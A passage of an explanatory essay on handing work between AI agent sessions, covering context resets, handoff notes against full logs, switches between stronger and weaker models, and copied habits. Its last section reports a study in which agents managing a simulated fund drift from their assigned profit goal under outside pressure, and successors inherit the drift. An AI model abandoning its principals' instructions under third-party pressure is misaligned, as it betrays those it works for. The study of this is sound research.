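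A developer should therefore reset the session when continuing is expected to hurt performance more than the handoff would. Suppose 100 steps of a task remain, and the agent gets three in 100 wrong in its crowded context window but would get only one in 100 wrong in a fresh session. Continuing then causes two extra errors on average, so a reset is worthwhile if the handoff causes fewer than two. With only ten steps left, continuing causes 0.2 extra errors on average, and the agent should probably finish the job.

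The decision to hand off should therefore depend on how much work remains as well as on the session's current quality. A handoff may be justified for a slightly impaired session with a lot of work left, but not for a badly impaired one that is nearly finished. The comparison should also include token use and delay, and it should weight errors by the harm they do, since repeating a payment is far worse than wasting some time on a repair that has already failed.

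An agent can't easily estimate either side of the comparison from inside a session. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a tool for compacting their own context. Without prompting, the models did not recognize that their context had deteriorated. The researchers had to add a list of criteria for the models to check at fixed intervals, and a forced compaction in case the models still did nothing. The researchers noted that the strongest models might not need this help.

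The usual automatic triggers for compaction also cause problems, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). A harness that waits until the context window is nearly full lets outdated or mistaken text affect many steps before it is removed. One that compacts at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and delete information the agent is still using. This is another reason to hand over at the end of a subtask, when a handoff usually loses the least information.

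Resetting very often doesn't solve the problem, because each handoff loses information and the losses compound. An agent can recover some of the missing facts from its files or log, but that takes time and refills the context window.

The balance between resets and continuous sessions also shifts when the model changes, as it did for Anthropic between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the two on a single model, which is needed to measure the gain from a reset.

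## Whether a full written log replaces having done the work

A reset empties an agent's context window, but the harness can keep the log of every earlier session. If an agent that reads this log does as well as one that did the work, the developer can restore everything a reset loses, and the remaining problems are cost and space.

Patel's saxophone example suggests that even a perfect record of someone else's attempts can't replace making one's own. To test this with agents, a researcher needs a task that takes several attempts to learn, and must know its lessons in advance. Otherwise, when a successor fails, the researcher can't tell whether its predecessor understood a lesson but left it out of the log, or never understood it.

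### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 tasks of this kind. Each is a "world", a small text program with rules that the agent has to discover. The agent reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions, and reads the resulting screen. A life is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. The agent isn't told the goal, but a row of five marks on the screen shows its progress. Its score for a life is the highest mark it reached.

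One of these worlds has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how the agent must set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second button completes the operation only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one further move beforehand. If three moves pass after the first button without a correct completion, everything stops. Four completions light all the marks.

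An agent exploring this world sees lamps change and lives end. When the second button fails, the cause could be a wrong dial, the missing move or the time limit. A single life rarely contains enough attempts to tell these apart, so the agent has to compare several lives to find what the failures have in common.

Each world comes in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and winning moves, and consecutive lives always use different versions. Copying the winning moves from one version to another reaches the goal at most 5 percent of the time, so a successor needs to know the rules. The objects have invented names so a model can't guess the rules from its training.

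Each world also has a designer's note that states all the rules in at most 300 characters, about two or three sentences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model Liu used to check the worlds, reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives without the note and in 95.8 percent with it. Even a fairly weak model can therefore act on rules written in a short note, which makes the worlds easier to hand over than the saxophone. The wording still mattered, because several notes that stated every rule failed the check until Liu reworded them.

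### Four ways to pass on eight lives

Liu had models play eight lives in each world under four conditions, all using the same versions in the same order. In three conditions, a new agent played each life. In the fourth, a single agent played all eight and kept the whole history.

| Condition | What the agent has when a life begins | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and the life just played |
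| Compaction relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The log of every life so far |
| Record relay | The log of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory | Its own conversation from every earlier life | No note |

The relay is the usual chain of handoff notes. Liu's log contains the screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning. Only the single agent in the memory condition keeps its reasoning. Scores are averages over the last four lives, after agents have had time to learn.

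All six models that Liu tested learned less in the relay than as a single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 marks alone and 3.77 in the relay, and it reached the goal in 74 percent of late lives alone and 57 percent in the relay. Across the six models, the handoff loss ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 marks, or between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from having its history. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent in roughly its third life.

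The compiler project and the port of Bun lacked this comparison. The loss is substantial, but it slows learning rather than stopping it. On average, the relay's scores were still rising in the eighth life.

### Splitting the loss

Each condition differs from its neighbor in one respect, so the differences between their scores divide the handoff loss into three parts. Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most. On its ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the relay, 3.47 when the writer could read the full log, 4.29 when the next agent received the log itself, and 4.24 as a single agent. Its loss of 2.59 marks therefore breaks down as follows:

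4.24 − 1.65 = (3.47 − 1.65) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (4.24 − 4.29)

2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 − 0.05

The 1.82 marks are the loss from repeated compression, where each note summarizes the previous note instead of the evidence. The 0.82 marks are the loss from compressing the evidence once, into 300 characters. The last term, the loss from changing the agent, is about zero.

| Part of the loss, in marks | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
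|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| One compression | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Change of agent | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

In these ten worlds, the log replaced having done the work. A new GPT-6 Astra agent that read the log scored half a mark higher than the agent that had played every life. One possible reason is that the log leaves out the old agent's reasoning, including its wrong guesses, which can mislead a model later in a session. But ten worlds are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from −0.57 to 0.53, so changing the agent could still lower the score by about half a mark, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it could lower the score by more than 0.8.

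Liu reports that having the writer read the full log recovers 70 percent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is high partly because Astra gained from the change of agent, which makes its total loss smaller. Repeated compression accounts for 60 percent of the 1.80 marks that Astra lost to compression of either kind, and for slightly less than half of the marks that GPT-5.6 Terra lost this way. Terra was worse at condensing a full log, so giving it the log helped less.

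Choosing the worlds with the largest losses also exaggerates the effect, because most models played only three chains per world, and a world could be chosen because those three happened to go badly. But luck can't explain most of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss. Liu ran more chains on the same worlds, using requests that were worded differently but asked for notes of the same length. These chains scored between 1.57 and 1.98, close to the original 1.65.

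The result for all 56 worlds avoids this problem. Letting the writer read the full log raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16 marks, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 60 percent. The 0.39 estimate is quite uncertain, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.64.

### Longer notes and better instructions

A developer whose agents write poor notes would probably start by improving the instructions. Liu tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds. One version told the writer to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one. Another told it to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open. A third asked it to say which rules it had verified and to record observations it could not explain.

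| Average marks, GPT-6.1 Sol | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
| Keep a ledger | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Mark what is verified, record the unexplained | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Plain request, writer reads the full log | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

None of the instructions helped much, and two did slightly worse than the plain request at the same length. In the experiments on stop labels and structured notes, by contrast, the format of a note made a clear difference. The relevant facts there were already in the history, and the note only had to preserve them. Liu's writers often had not yet worked out the rule, so no heading could get them to write it down.

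A longer note did help. With 1,500 characters, an ordinary chain scored 3.83, more than a chain whose writers had the same space and the full log. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the advantage of rereading the log disappeared once the notes were five times as long. Liu attributes this to longer notes having room for raw observations as well as conclusions, which makes them a partial substitute for the log.

This limits Liu's practical advice from the experiment, which is to write every summary from the raw log. Real handoff notes are usually much longer than 300 characters, but a real project also contains far more than the five to eight facts that describe one of these worlds, so a note of several pages may be just as cramped for what it has to include. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment at that scale. The original results are also hard for others to check, because Liu is the only author and has not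 released the code. The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that the loss would be as large in software engineering.

### Observations nobody knew to record

Liu attributes the loss to notes containing only what their writers have concluded. When a rule takes several lives to work out, most agents in the chain have only scattered observations. They don't know these observations matter and leave them out of their notes, so the next agent can't compare them with its own.

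The pattern of losses fits this account. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it could solve alone within two lives, because one life was enough to reach the conclusion. It lost 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved. Weaker models lost little in some of the hardest worlds, since they learned little there even with their whole history. A better model therefore still has the loss, but on harder problems.

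The contents of the notes support the same conclusion. On the ten worst worlds, 16 percent of the text in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes gave true rules and 65 percent described what had happened in a single game. On ten worlds without loss, 44 percent gave true rules and 48 percent described a single game. Writers who could read the full log recorded 47 percent of the facts correctly in their notes, compared with 24 percent in ordinary notes on the same worlds.

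The tacit knowledge in Liu's experiment is of a more ordinary kind than skill at the saxophone. It consists of observations that anyone could have written down if they had known they would matter. A nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse may come partly from such observations, for example that he answers more slowly than yesterday, has left his tea, and no longer complains about the food. These are easy to describe but don't seem worth charting.

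*KVMem* (2026) argues that any summary that discards information must turn some different histories into the same text. If a later question depends on how those histories differed, nobody can answer it from the summary. Suppose that in the database example, the first session's test output includes a warning about time zones. The agent ignores it because every test passes, so the warning doesn't appear in any handoff note. Six sessions later, some reports are off by an hour. An agent with only the notes has to search for the cause from scratch, while one with the log can find the warning in seconds.

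The log gives agents a clear advantage over people here. An agent's developer can go back to evidence when it becomes relevant, provided the agent saw it and the harness saved it. A hospital can't do this with the patient's tea, because no one recorded it.

### Why a chain levels off

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that when each summary replaces the last, errors grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake stored in one summary also affects what goes into the next. A memory that keeps raw copies should avoid this. Liu's relay chains kept improving for eight lives, which is better than the prediction might suggest, and the changes in their notes show why.

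Liu graded the notes by giving each one to another model, which answered a multiple-choice question about each fact about the world or chose "the note does not say". The share of facts that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30 percent after the first life to 50 percent after the fifth, then stayed there. A fact that was correct in one note was also correct in the next note 89 percent of the time, and a fact that was absent from one note appeared in the next 14 percent of the time.

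A rough calculation, which Liu does not make, shows how these two rates produce a plateau. Let *p* be the share of facts that a note states correctly. The next note then has

0.89*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*)

The share levels off when each handoff loses as many facts as it gains, which happens at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56 percent. A chain that starts at 30 percent would reach 48 percent in the fifth note and 53 percent in the eighth, close to the 50 percent that Liu observed. If later agents never rediscovered anything, the share would drop to 13 percent by the eighth note and keep falling toward zero, as the first session's knowledge does in the earlier arithmetic with 95 percent retention.

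The calculation treats a wrong statement like a missing one and uses the same two rates for every fact and every handoff. Real facts vary in difficulty, and agents find the easy ones early, so the facts still missing later are mostly hard. This may be why the observed share leveled off sooner and a little lower. The average also hides large differences between worlds. In worlds like the one with dials and lamps, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes stated only 17 percent of the facts.

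On these assumptions, raising retention from 89 to 95 percent would help a long chain about as much as doubling the rate of discovery to 28 percent. The first change would lift the plateau to 74 percent and the second to 72 percent. Most advice on handoff notes is about retention, which was already fairly high in these chains. The full log helped with discovery, because its reader could compare several sessions.

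### Chains of people playing video games

Liu based the experiment on one with people, who seemed to lose much less. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, knowing little more than which keys to use. Afterwards they wrote a message for the next player, and their bonus depended partly on how well that player did. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could add to, change or delete.

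The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Some players did far worse than their predecessors, but the next player often recovered, because weak players tended to leave the message mostly unchanged.

Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average individual after roughly the same number of lives. The areas under the two sets of learning curves had a correlation of 0.87 across games.

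That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be just as high if the chains had learned at half the speed in every game. It shows that games that were hard for individuals were also hard for chains. The match in levels and lives supports the claim more directly, but Tessler and colleagues do not express it as a loss that can be compared with Liu's 0.64 marks.

Several differences prevent a verdict on whether people hand over better than agents:

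- The human players met the same levels as their predecessors, so they could pass on a route. Liu's agents met a new version each time and could use only rules.
- People had two lives before writing, and their messages could grow. Liu's agents had one life and 300 characters.
- The games had walls, keys and monsters, and people already know how such things tend to behave. Liu removed clues of this kind on purpose.
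- The people who played alone came from a different recruitment platform, had different pay, and may have taken more risks because their lives were unlimited.

The editable message probably isn't the decisive difference, since asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98. But the note was limited to 300 characters, so it couldn't grow as the human messages did. People can play a graphical version of Liu's worlds, so a direct comparison is possible, but Liu does not report one.

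### Taking over an unfinished repair

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, while it was fixing reported faults in open-source projects. They stopped it after its first code change, its first test result, or its first change following a failed test, which gave 181 handoff points from 75 tasks. They then had three successor models continue the work, for 2,172 runs in total. Each run started from exactly the same files as the predecessor left, with one of four kinds of context.

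These are the results when Qwen took over from Qwen. An event is one agent action or one tool output, and the prompt sizes are medians across all three successors.

| What the successor received besides the files | Size of first prompt, characters | Median events | Total prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 7,200 | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Log | 87,000 | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
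| Prose summary | 9,800 | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |

The notes were only about 2,700 characters long without the task description, which every prompt includes, while the log was about 80,000. Compared with the notes, the log saved the successor another dozen events but led to only two or three more solved tasks out of 181. It also used more tokens overall, because the model processes the whole log again at every step.

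The log helped the other two successors more. Gemma solved 49.2 percent of tasks with the log and about 44 percent with either kind of note. Devstral also solved 49.2 percent with the log, compared with 44 to 45 percent with notes and 34.3 percent with the files alone.

The largest savings came where the predecessor had seen a test fail and changed something in response, as in the database example. At these 31 handoff points, Qwen without notes needed a median of 122 events and solved 11 tasks. It solved 15 with the log and 14 with each kind of note. The files show the latest change but not which failed test led to it.

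These trials measure well what a successor saves by knowing the history, but they do not measure the handoff loss, because no uninterrupted agent continued from the same points for comparison. At 61 of the 181 points, the fault had already been repaired and the successor only had to leave the repair intact. There was also only one handoff, and the notes came directly from the log. In Liu's terms, the notes were compressed once rather than repeatedly, which may be why they did nearly as well as the log in the Qwen trials.

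In one task, only the successor with the log succeeded, because the exact history mattered. In another, successors with the log or the prose summary solved the problem, but the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed. KC and Budathoki also saw some successors waste effort separating dead ends in the log from useful evidence, and others follow a predecessor's mistaken interpretation without checking it.

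### Plans that look like facts

Rereading the log doesn't guarantee an accurate summary either. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined summaries from agents that carried out tasks in simulated apps. They also collected 29 compaction instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 of these require decisions or next steps as well as facts. The model that writes the summary therefore adds plans of its own, and the agent that continues from it can't distinguish those plans from what happened.

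In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the friend the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and earlier outputs supported only four of those entries.

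An entry without such support isn't necessarily wrong, since a sensible next step rarely appears in a tool's output. Min and Chen also did not trace how often successful runs, too, followed such entries. Their intervention is better evidence, because deleting the unsupported entries from each summary improved the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark.

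Only a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, so most were not inherited. They were most common in the first summary, which the model wrote directly from the history. Liu's remedy of going back to the log would therefore not remove them. Keeping the history in the context window avoids them. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1 percent of one set of tasks with its full history and 76.8 percent with summaries. All six models that Li and colleagues tested also did better with full history than with structured notes.

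According to *CliffCompaction*, a model with a mostly correct summary behaves as if it had all the information and doesn't go back to the original files, so small omissions accumulate unnoticed. At each compaction, the paper's method discards the previous summary instead of summarizing it again, and shortens only what has happened since. This keeps recent text accurate but loses everything older.

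### When the log outgrows the window

Liu says that keeping the raw log for the next writer uses storage rather than context. That is true for the agent that does the work, but the writer of the note still has to read the log. In Liu's worlds, the log covers at most eight lives of 60 moves each. If every session instead filled a window of 200,000 tokens, the log would fill even a million-token window after five sessions, and the writer could no longer read all of it at once.

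The amount of reading also grows quickly. If the writer at each handoff rereads every log so far, the first writer reads one session log, the second reads two, and the total after *n* handoffs is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For 20 handoffs that is 210 session logs, or 42 million tokens, compared with four million if each writer reads only the latest session's log. A developer could reduce this by summarizing the older sessions once, but then the writer is again working from summaries.

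Searching the log is more practical. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code improve another model's harness over many rounds. A single evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, so they stored the logs as files and let the agent search them with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round.

They also tested the agent without the logs. On a text classification task, the harnesses it designed with access to the logs had a median accuracy of 50.0 percent, compared with 34.9 percent when it had only scores and summaries and 34.6 percent when it had only scores. The summaries therefore added almost nothing. The agent had to find out why earlier designs had failed, which depends on details more than most work does, and it was not taking over a half-finished job. Even so, the result shows that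 an agent can make good use of a log far larger than its context window.

A search finds only what the agent thinks to look for. In the time zone example, an agent would probably search for "time zone" once the reports were off by an hour. In the world with dials and lamps, it wouldn't know to search for the lamps. Liu's agents and writers had every earlier life in front of them and could notice a pattern without looking for it, so their results may not carry over to logs that agents have to search.

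Long logs also contain information that is no longer true. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) studied agents that used the log of an earlier, completed task to help with a new one. The full log gave them outdated values along with the useful procedure, and it helped less as histories grew longer. A short account drawn from the same log and written for the new task raised the success rate to 62.3 percent and used 48.9 percent fewer tokens during the work. The writer of that account knew what the new task was, an advantage that someone writing a handoff note mid-project usually lacks. A harness could provide the same advantage by waiting until the successor has a specific question before summarizing the relevant part of the log.

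### Reasoning that the log leaves out

Many logs contain the agent's actions and their results but not the reasoning between them. Liu's logs also left out the reasoning, yet new agents still matched the agent that remembered everything. However, a capable reader could work out the rules of those worlds again from the screens.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied when this gap matters. They had an agent work through 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and the web, with most of its earlier reasoning deleted after each step. Actions and outputs stayed in the context. Most of the old reasoning was evidently unnecessary, since the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. The agent also used about a quarter fewer input tokens.

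The exceptions were conclusions that existed only in the agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked how often the agent later had to derive something again, reason further about it or change its plan. This happened in 67.3 percent of cases when a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, and in 36.2 percent once the agent had put it into code, a file or some other output. Part of the gap could arise because agents write their conclusions down when a problem is nearly settled. But a few controlled tests support the view that an agent needs its reasoning less once it has recorded the result. Deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, while deleting reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code made no difference.

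A decision not to do something is especially likely to exist only in the reasoning, because it produces no action. In the database example, a log of commands and outputs contains the two repairs that the agent tried. If the agent also rejected a third repair because it would have slowed down every query, the log doesn't include that decision. A successor may then try that repair, see the test pass and keep it. A developer who doesn't save the reasoning can reduce this risk by having the agent record each option and its reason for rejecting it at the time.

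## Whether it helps that the successor is the same model

A recorded reason is useful only if the successor understands it as the predecessor meant it, and people often think they have explained something when they haven't. Two sessions of one model have the same training, so they might misunderstand each other less often. But they also have the same weaknesses, so the successor may overlook its predecessor's errors.

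### What interns thought they had explained

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, tested how well interns on a children's ward in Chicago could judge their own handoffs. The conditions for a handoff were good. The departing intern handed over at 11:30 each morning in a dedicated room, with senior residents present, and also supplied a written document. Right afterwards, an interviewer asked the departing intern to predict what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient. At one o'clock, an interviewer asked the incoming intern for the actual list. Both interns could look at the written document while they answered.

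For 60 percent of the 72 patients, the successor's top item was not the one the predecessor expected. For 40 percent, the successor did not mention the expected item. The 40 percent figure is the better measure of loss, because a successor who ranks a fact third still knows it. Predecessors expected successors to name 2.6 items per patient, but successors named 1.6. Successors also left out the predecessor's reason for an item 60 percent of the time.

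The interns successfully passed on about two thirds of tasks and "if this happens, do that" instructions, compared with 38 percent of background facts. A coding agent's note may contain both a task, such as "run the tests again after the next change," and a background fact, such as the reason for rejecting a repair.

Neither side noticed the problem. Incoming interns rated how well the handoff had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10. Departing interns got no better at handoffs over the year, perhaps because nobody told them what their successors had missed. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) quotes Boaz Keysar, one of the researchers: "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood". He thought hospitals should count this as a drawback when they shorten doctors' hours.

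### The same training and an empty context window

Chang and colleagues think speakers make this mistake because they know what they mean, so their words seem clear to them. Arora adds, in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, which reprints the study, that people make it most with those they know best, because they assume the other person already has the information. If so, two sessions of one model could be especially prone to it, since they have more in common than any two people do.

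One result from the Chicago ward, however, suggests that a common background can make a handoff easier. Some of the departing interns were visiting from family medicine programs at other hospitals, and their odds of getting the most important item across were about a sixth as high as their colleagues'. That estimate comes from a small number of visitors and is very uncertain, and the visitors were new to the ward as well as trained in another specialty.

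The two findings are compatible if common knowledge helps when the reader has it and hurts when the writer wrongly assumes the reader has it. Two sessions of one model have the same general knowledge, so the predecessor doesn't need to explain what a database query is, but the successor doesn't know what happened in the first session. When the agent in the database example writes its note, the whole session is still in its context window, so "the ordering problem" is a clear enough name to it for the test that fails only after one other test. The successor knows the same words but can't tell which ordering the note refers to.

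A direct test would give a model two notes on the same session, one it had written itself and one by a different but equally able model. The nearest evidence comes from KC and Budathoki's interrupted repairs, where Qwen, which had begun the work, lost less than Gemma and Devstral when notes replaced the log. This would be expected if a model found notes on its own work easier to follow. But the three models also differ in ability, and the gap amounts to a handful of tasks.

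### When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one

Developers sometimes switch models in the middle of a task. They may start with a cheap model and bring in a stronger one if it struggles, or have a strong model do the difficult part and a cheap one finish. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both kinds of switch across 500 tasks that required fixing real software bugs. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

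The successor always received the files as its predecessor had left them. In addition, it received one of the following:

- the full log
- a summary by the predecessor
- a summary that the successor wrote after reading the log, and then worked from alone
- only a short message that another agent had worked on the task

Ganz and colleagues tried each of these at seven points in the task and in both directions, and also ran every model alone. That makes 58 setups for each pair and 58,000 runs in total.

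The table shows the share of the quality gap that each handoff recovered. Zero percent means the chain solved no more tasks than the weaker model alone, and 100 percent means it solved as many as the stronger model alone.

| What the successor received besides the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
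| Successor's own summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No log or summary | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

With the full log, the stronger model made up less than half of the gap. Dropping the log raised Claude's solve rate by 3.1 percentage points and GPT's by 12.2, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. A weaker model's log contains wrong theories and failed attempts, which may influence a stronger model much as its own errors do within a session.

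For Claude, passing on the full log also wasted money. It cost an average of $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 when Opus worked alone from the start, largely because Opus had to process Haiku's long log again at every step. Stopping Haiku, discarding its work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

The quality of the work in the log seems to matter more than which model produced it. If the only problem were that another model had written the log, dropping it would help whichever model took over. But when the weaker model took over, dropping the log made the results worse for both pairs.

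The type of work matters. Ganz and colleagues also tested the GPT models on 200 questions that require searching the web, and Sol recovered 96 percent of the gap when it continued from Luna's full log. This may be because search results are useful to any model, while a log of failed repairs mostly records the predecessor's mistaken idea of the fault.

These results don't show how much it helps for the successor to be the same model as its predecessor, because every handoff in the study was between a stronger model and a weaker one. Opus never took over from another Opus session, and no model took over from a different model of equal ability.

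Comparing the two kinds of summary tests this a little more directly. If models understood their own notes best, a successor should do better with its own summary than with its predecessor's. For the GPT models, who wrote the summary made no clear difference. For Claude, the predecessor's summary worked better in both directions, by 2.2 points when Opus took over and by 3.0 when Haiku did. Opus therefore did better with a note from the weaker Haiku than with its own. Perhaps having done the work helps a model write a useful note more than being the same model as the reader does. Ganz and colleagues do not treat this as a general result, since it appeared in only one of the two pairs.

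### Habits in the log

A log also contains examples of how the predecessor works. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested whether successors copy them. They gave models tasks split into sessions, with later sessions depending on earlier ones. In the shopping tasks, for example, an agent buys six compatible products, one per session, from a single budget. The researchers changed the model once, after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions, and normally gave the successor the full log, including the predecessor's reasoning.

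To find habits to measure, they had Claude Fable 5.1 read the logs and suggest features on which models might differ. Software then counted these features by fixed rules. One was the number of words in a search query, and another was how often the agent's reasoning mentioned the budget. For each habit, the researchers calculated how far the successor had moved from its own usual behavior toward its predecessor's:

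(*v*<sub>after</sub> − *v*<sub>successor</sub>) / (*v*<sub>predecessor</sub> − *v*<sub>successor</sub>)

Here *v*<sub>after</sub> is the successor's average after the handoff, and the other two values are each model's average when it works from its own history. A result of zero means the successor kept its own habit, and a result of one means it fully adopted its predecessor's.

With its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8 words per shopping query, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. After each inherited the other's log, the small model used about 7.9 words and the larger one about 4.5. These shifts covered 94% and 85% of the gap between the two models, so each took on most of the other's habit, whether or not it was a good one. With the small model's log, the larger model also mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small one did.

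Successors generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's log and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. This could have happened because the stronger model had bought better products in the earlier sessions. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs of histories that had succeeded and failed in the same earlier sessions. The effect was smaller but remained. That makes copied habits a plausible cause, though matched histories can still differ in other ways.

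The researchers then tried removing the reasoning from the log, or replacing the log with a summary of each session. These are the average scores across shopping, travel planning and web search:

| What the successor received | Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Log without reasoning | 25.3 | 12.5 |
| Summaries | 29.9 | 14.7 |

The best choice depended on which model was stronger, as it did for Ganz and colleagues, although the models and tasks were different. Summaries reduced the copying of habits. The shift in the larger model's query length fell from 0.85 to 0.46, and the small model stopped using longer queries altogether. As a result, the larger model picked up fewer bad habits, but the small one missed out on good habits and some useful facts.

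Choi and colleagues tested a handoff method for two models that take turns several times. It summarizes the weaker model's sessions before the stronger model takes over, but keeps the stronger model's log word for word. This scored higher than passing on the full log in all 16 comparisons. The method has no obvious use in a chain of one model, because no session comes from a stronger model than any other.

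### Two models of similar ability

One pair of models that Choi and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, comes close to the comparison that *The Handoff Tax* lacks. The two models come from different companies but did about equally well on series of mathematics and physics problems in which each step builds on earlier results.

| Score when continuing from | Qwen, physics | Gemma, physics | Qwen, mathematics | Gemma, mathematics |
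|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own history | 55.4 | 57.4 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| The other model's history | 58.9 | 54.0 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

Averaging over the two models separates the effect of authorship from the remaining difference in ability, because each model then appears once as predecessor and once as successor in each row. Choi and colleagues do not calculate these averages. In physics, the average is 56.4 when a model continues its own history and 56.45 when it continues the other model's. In mathematics, the averages are 26.8 and 27.05. On these figures, the models gained no advantage from continuing their own work.

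This fits with Liu's finding that changing the agent caused almost no loss in a chain that used one model throughout. If neither a new session nor a new model of similar ability does much harm when the successor has the full log, something else must cause most of the loss at handoffs. But the estimate is rough, because it comes from 20 series of physics problems and 40 of mathematics, each run once. Gemma's loss in physics grew from 3.4 to 12.1 points when the researchers included only histories with matching results, so an effect of several points in either direction remains possible.

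The two models still copied each other. In the shopping tasks, each model's query length moved almost nine tenths of the way toward the other's. Copying therefore doesn't require a stronger predecessor, and it isn't necessarily harmful. These models also inherited the full history, so the result doesn't show whether a model understands its own short notes better than another's.

### Goals in the log

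A successor that copies its predecessor's way of working might also copy its predecessor's goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that ran a simulated investment fund. The agents were instructed to maximize profit, but outside messages pressed them to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead. Working alone, all the newer models in the study kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, gave in to the pressure.

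The researchers then gave the newer models the log of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B drifted further, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit.

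Part of this drift may be unfinished work rather than a changed goal. Menon and colleagues measured how much of the fund was in the wrong stocks, and a successor inherits the stocks that its predecessor bought. In related trials, many successors invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings. The researchers count this as drift because the agents had instructions to use the entire budget for the goal. GPT-5-mini had trouble when the instructions did not explicitly include existing holdings in the budget, and consistently succeeded when they did. A handoff note that lists what the successor has to undo could prevent this mistake.

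The effect was also much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. They were told to put insured patients first and were pressured to put the sickest first. Of the models that took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The danger seems to depend on the task and the model, and it may be smaller for the newest models, which the study does not include.

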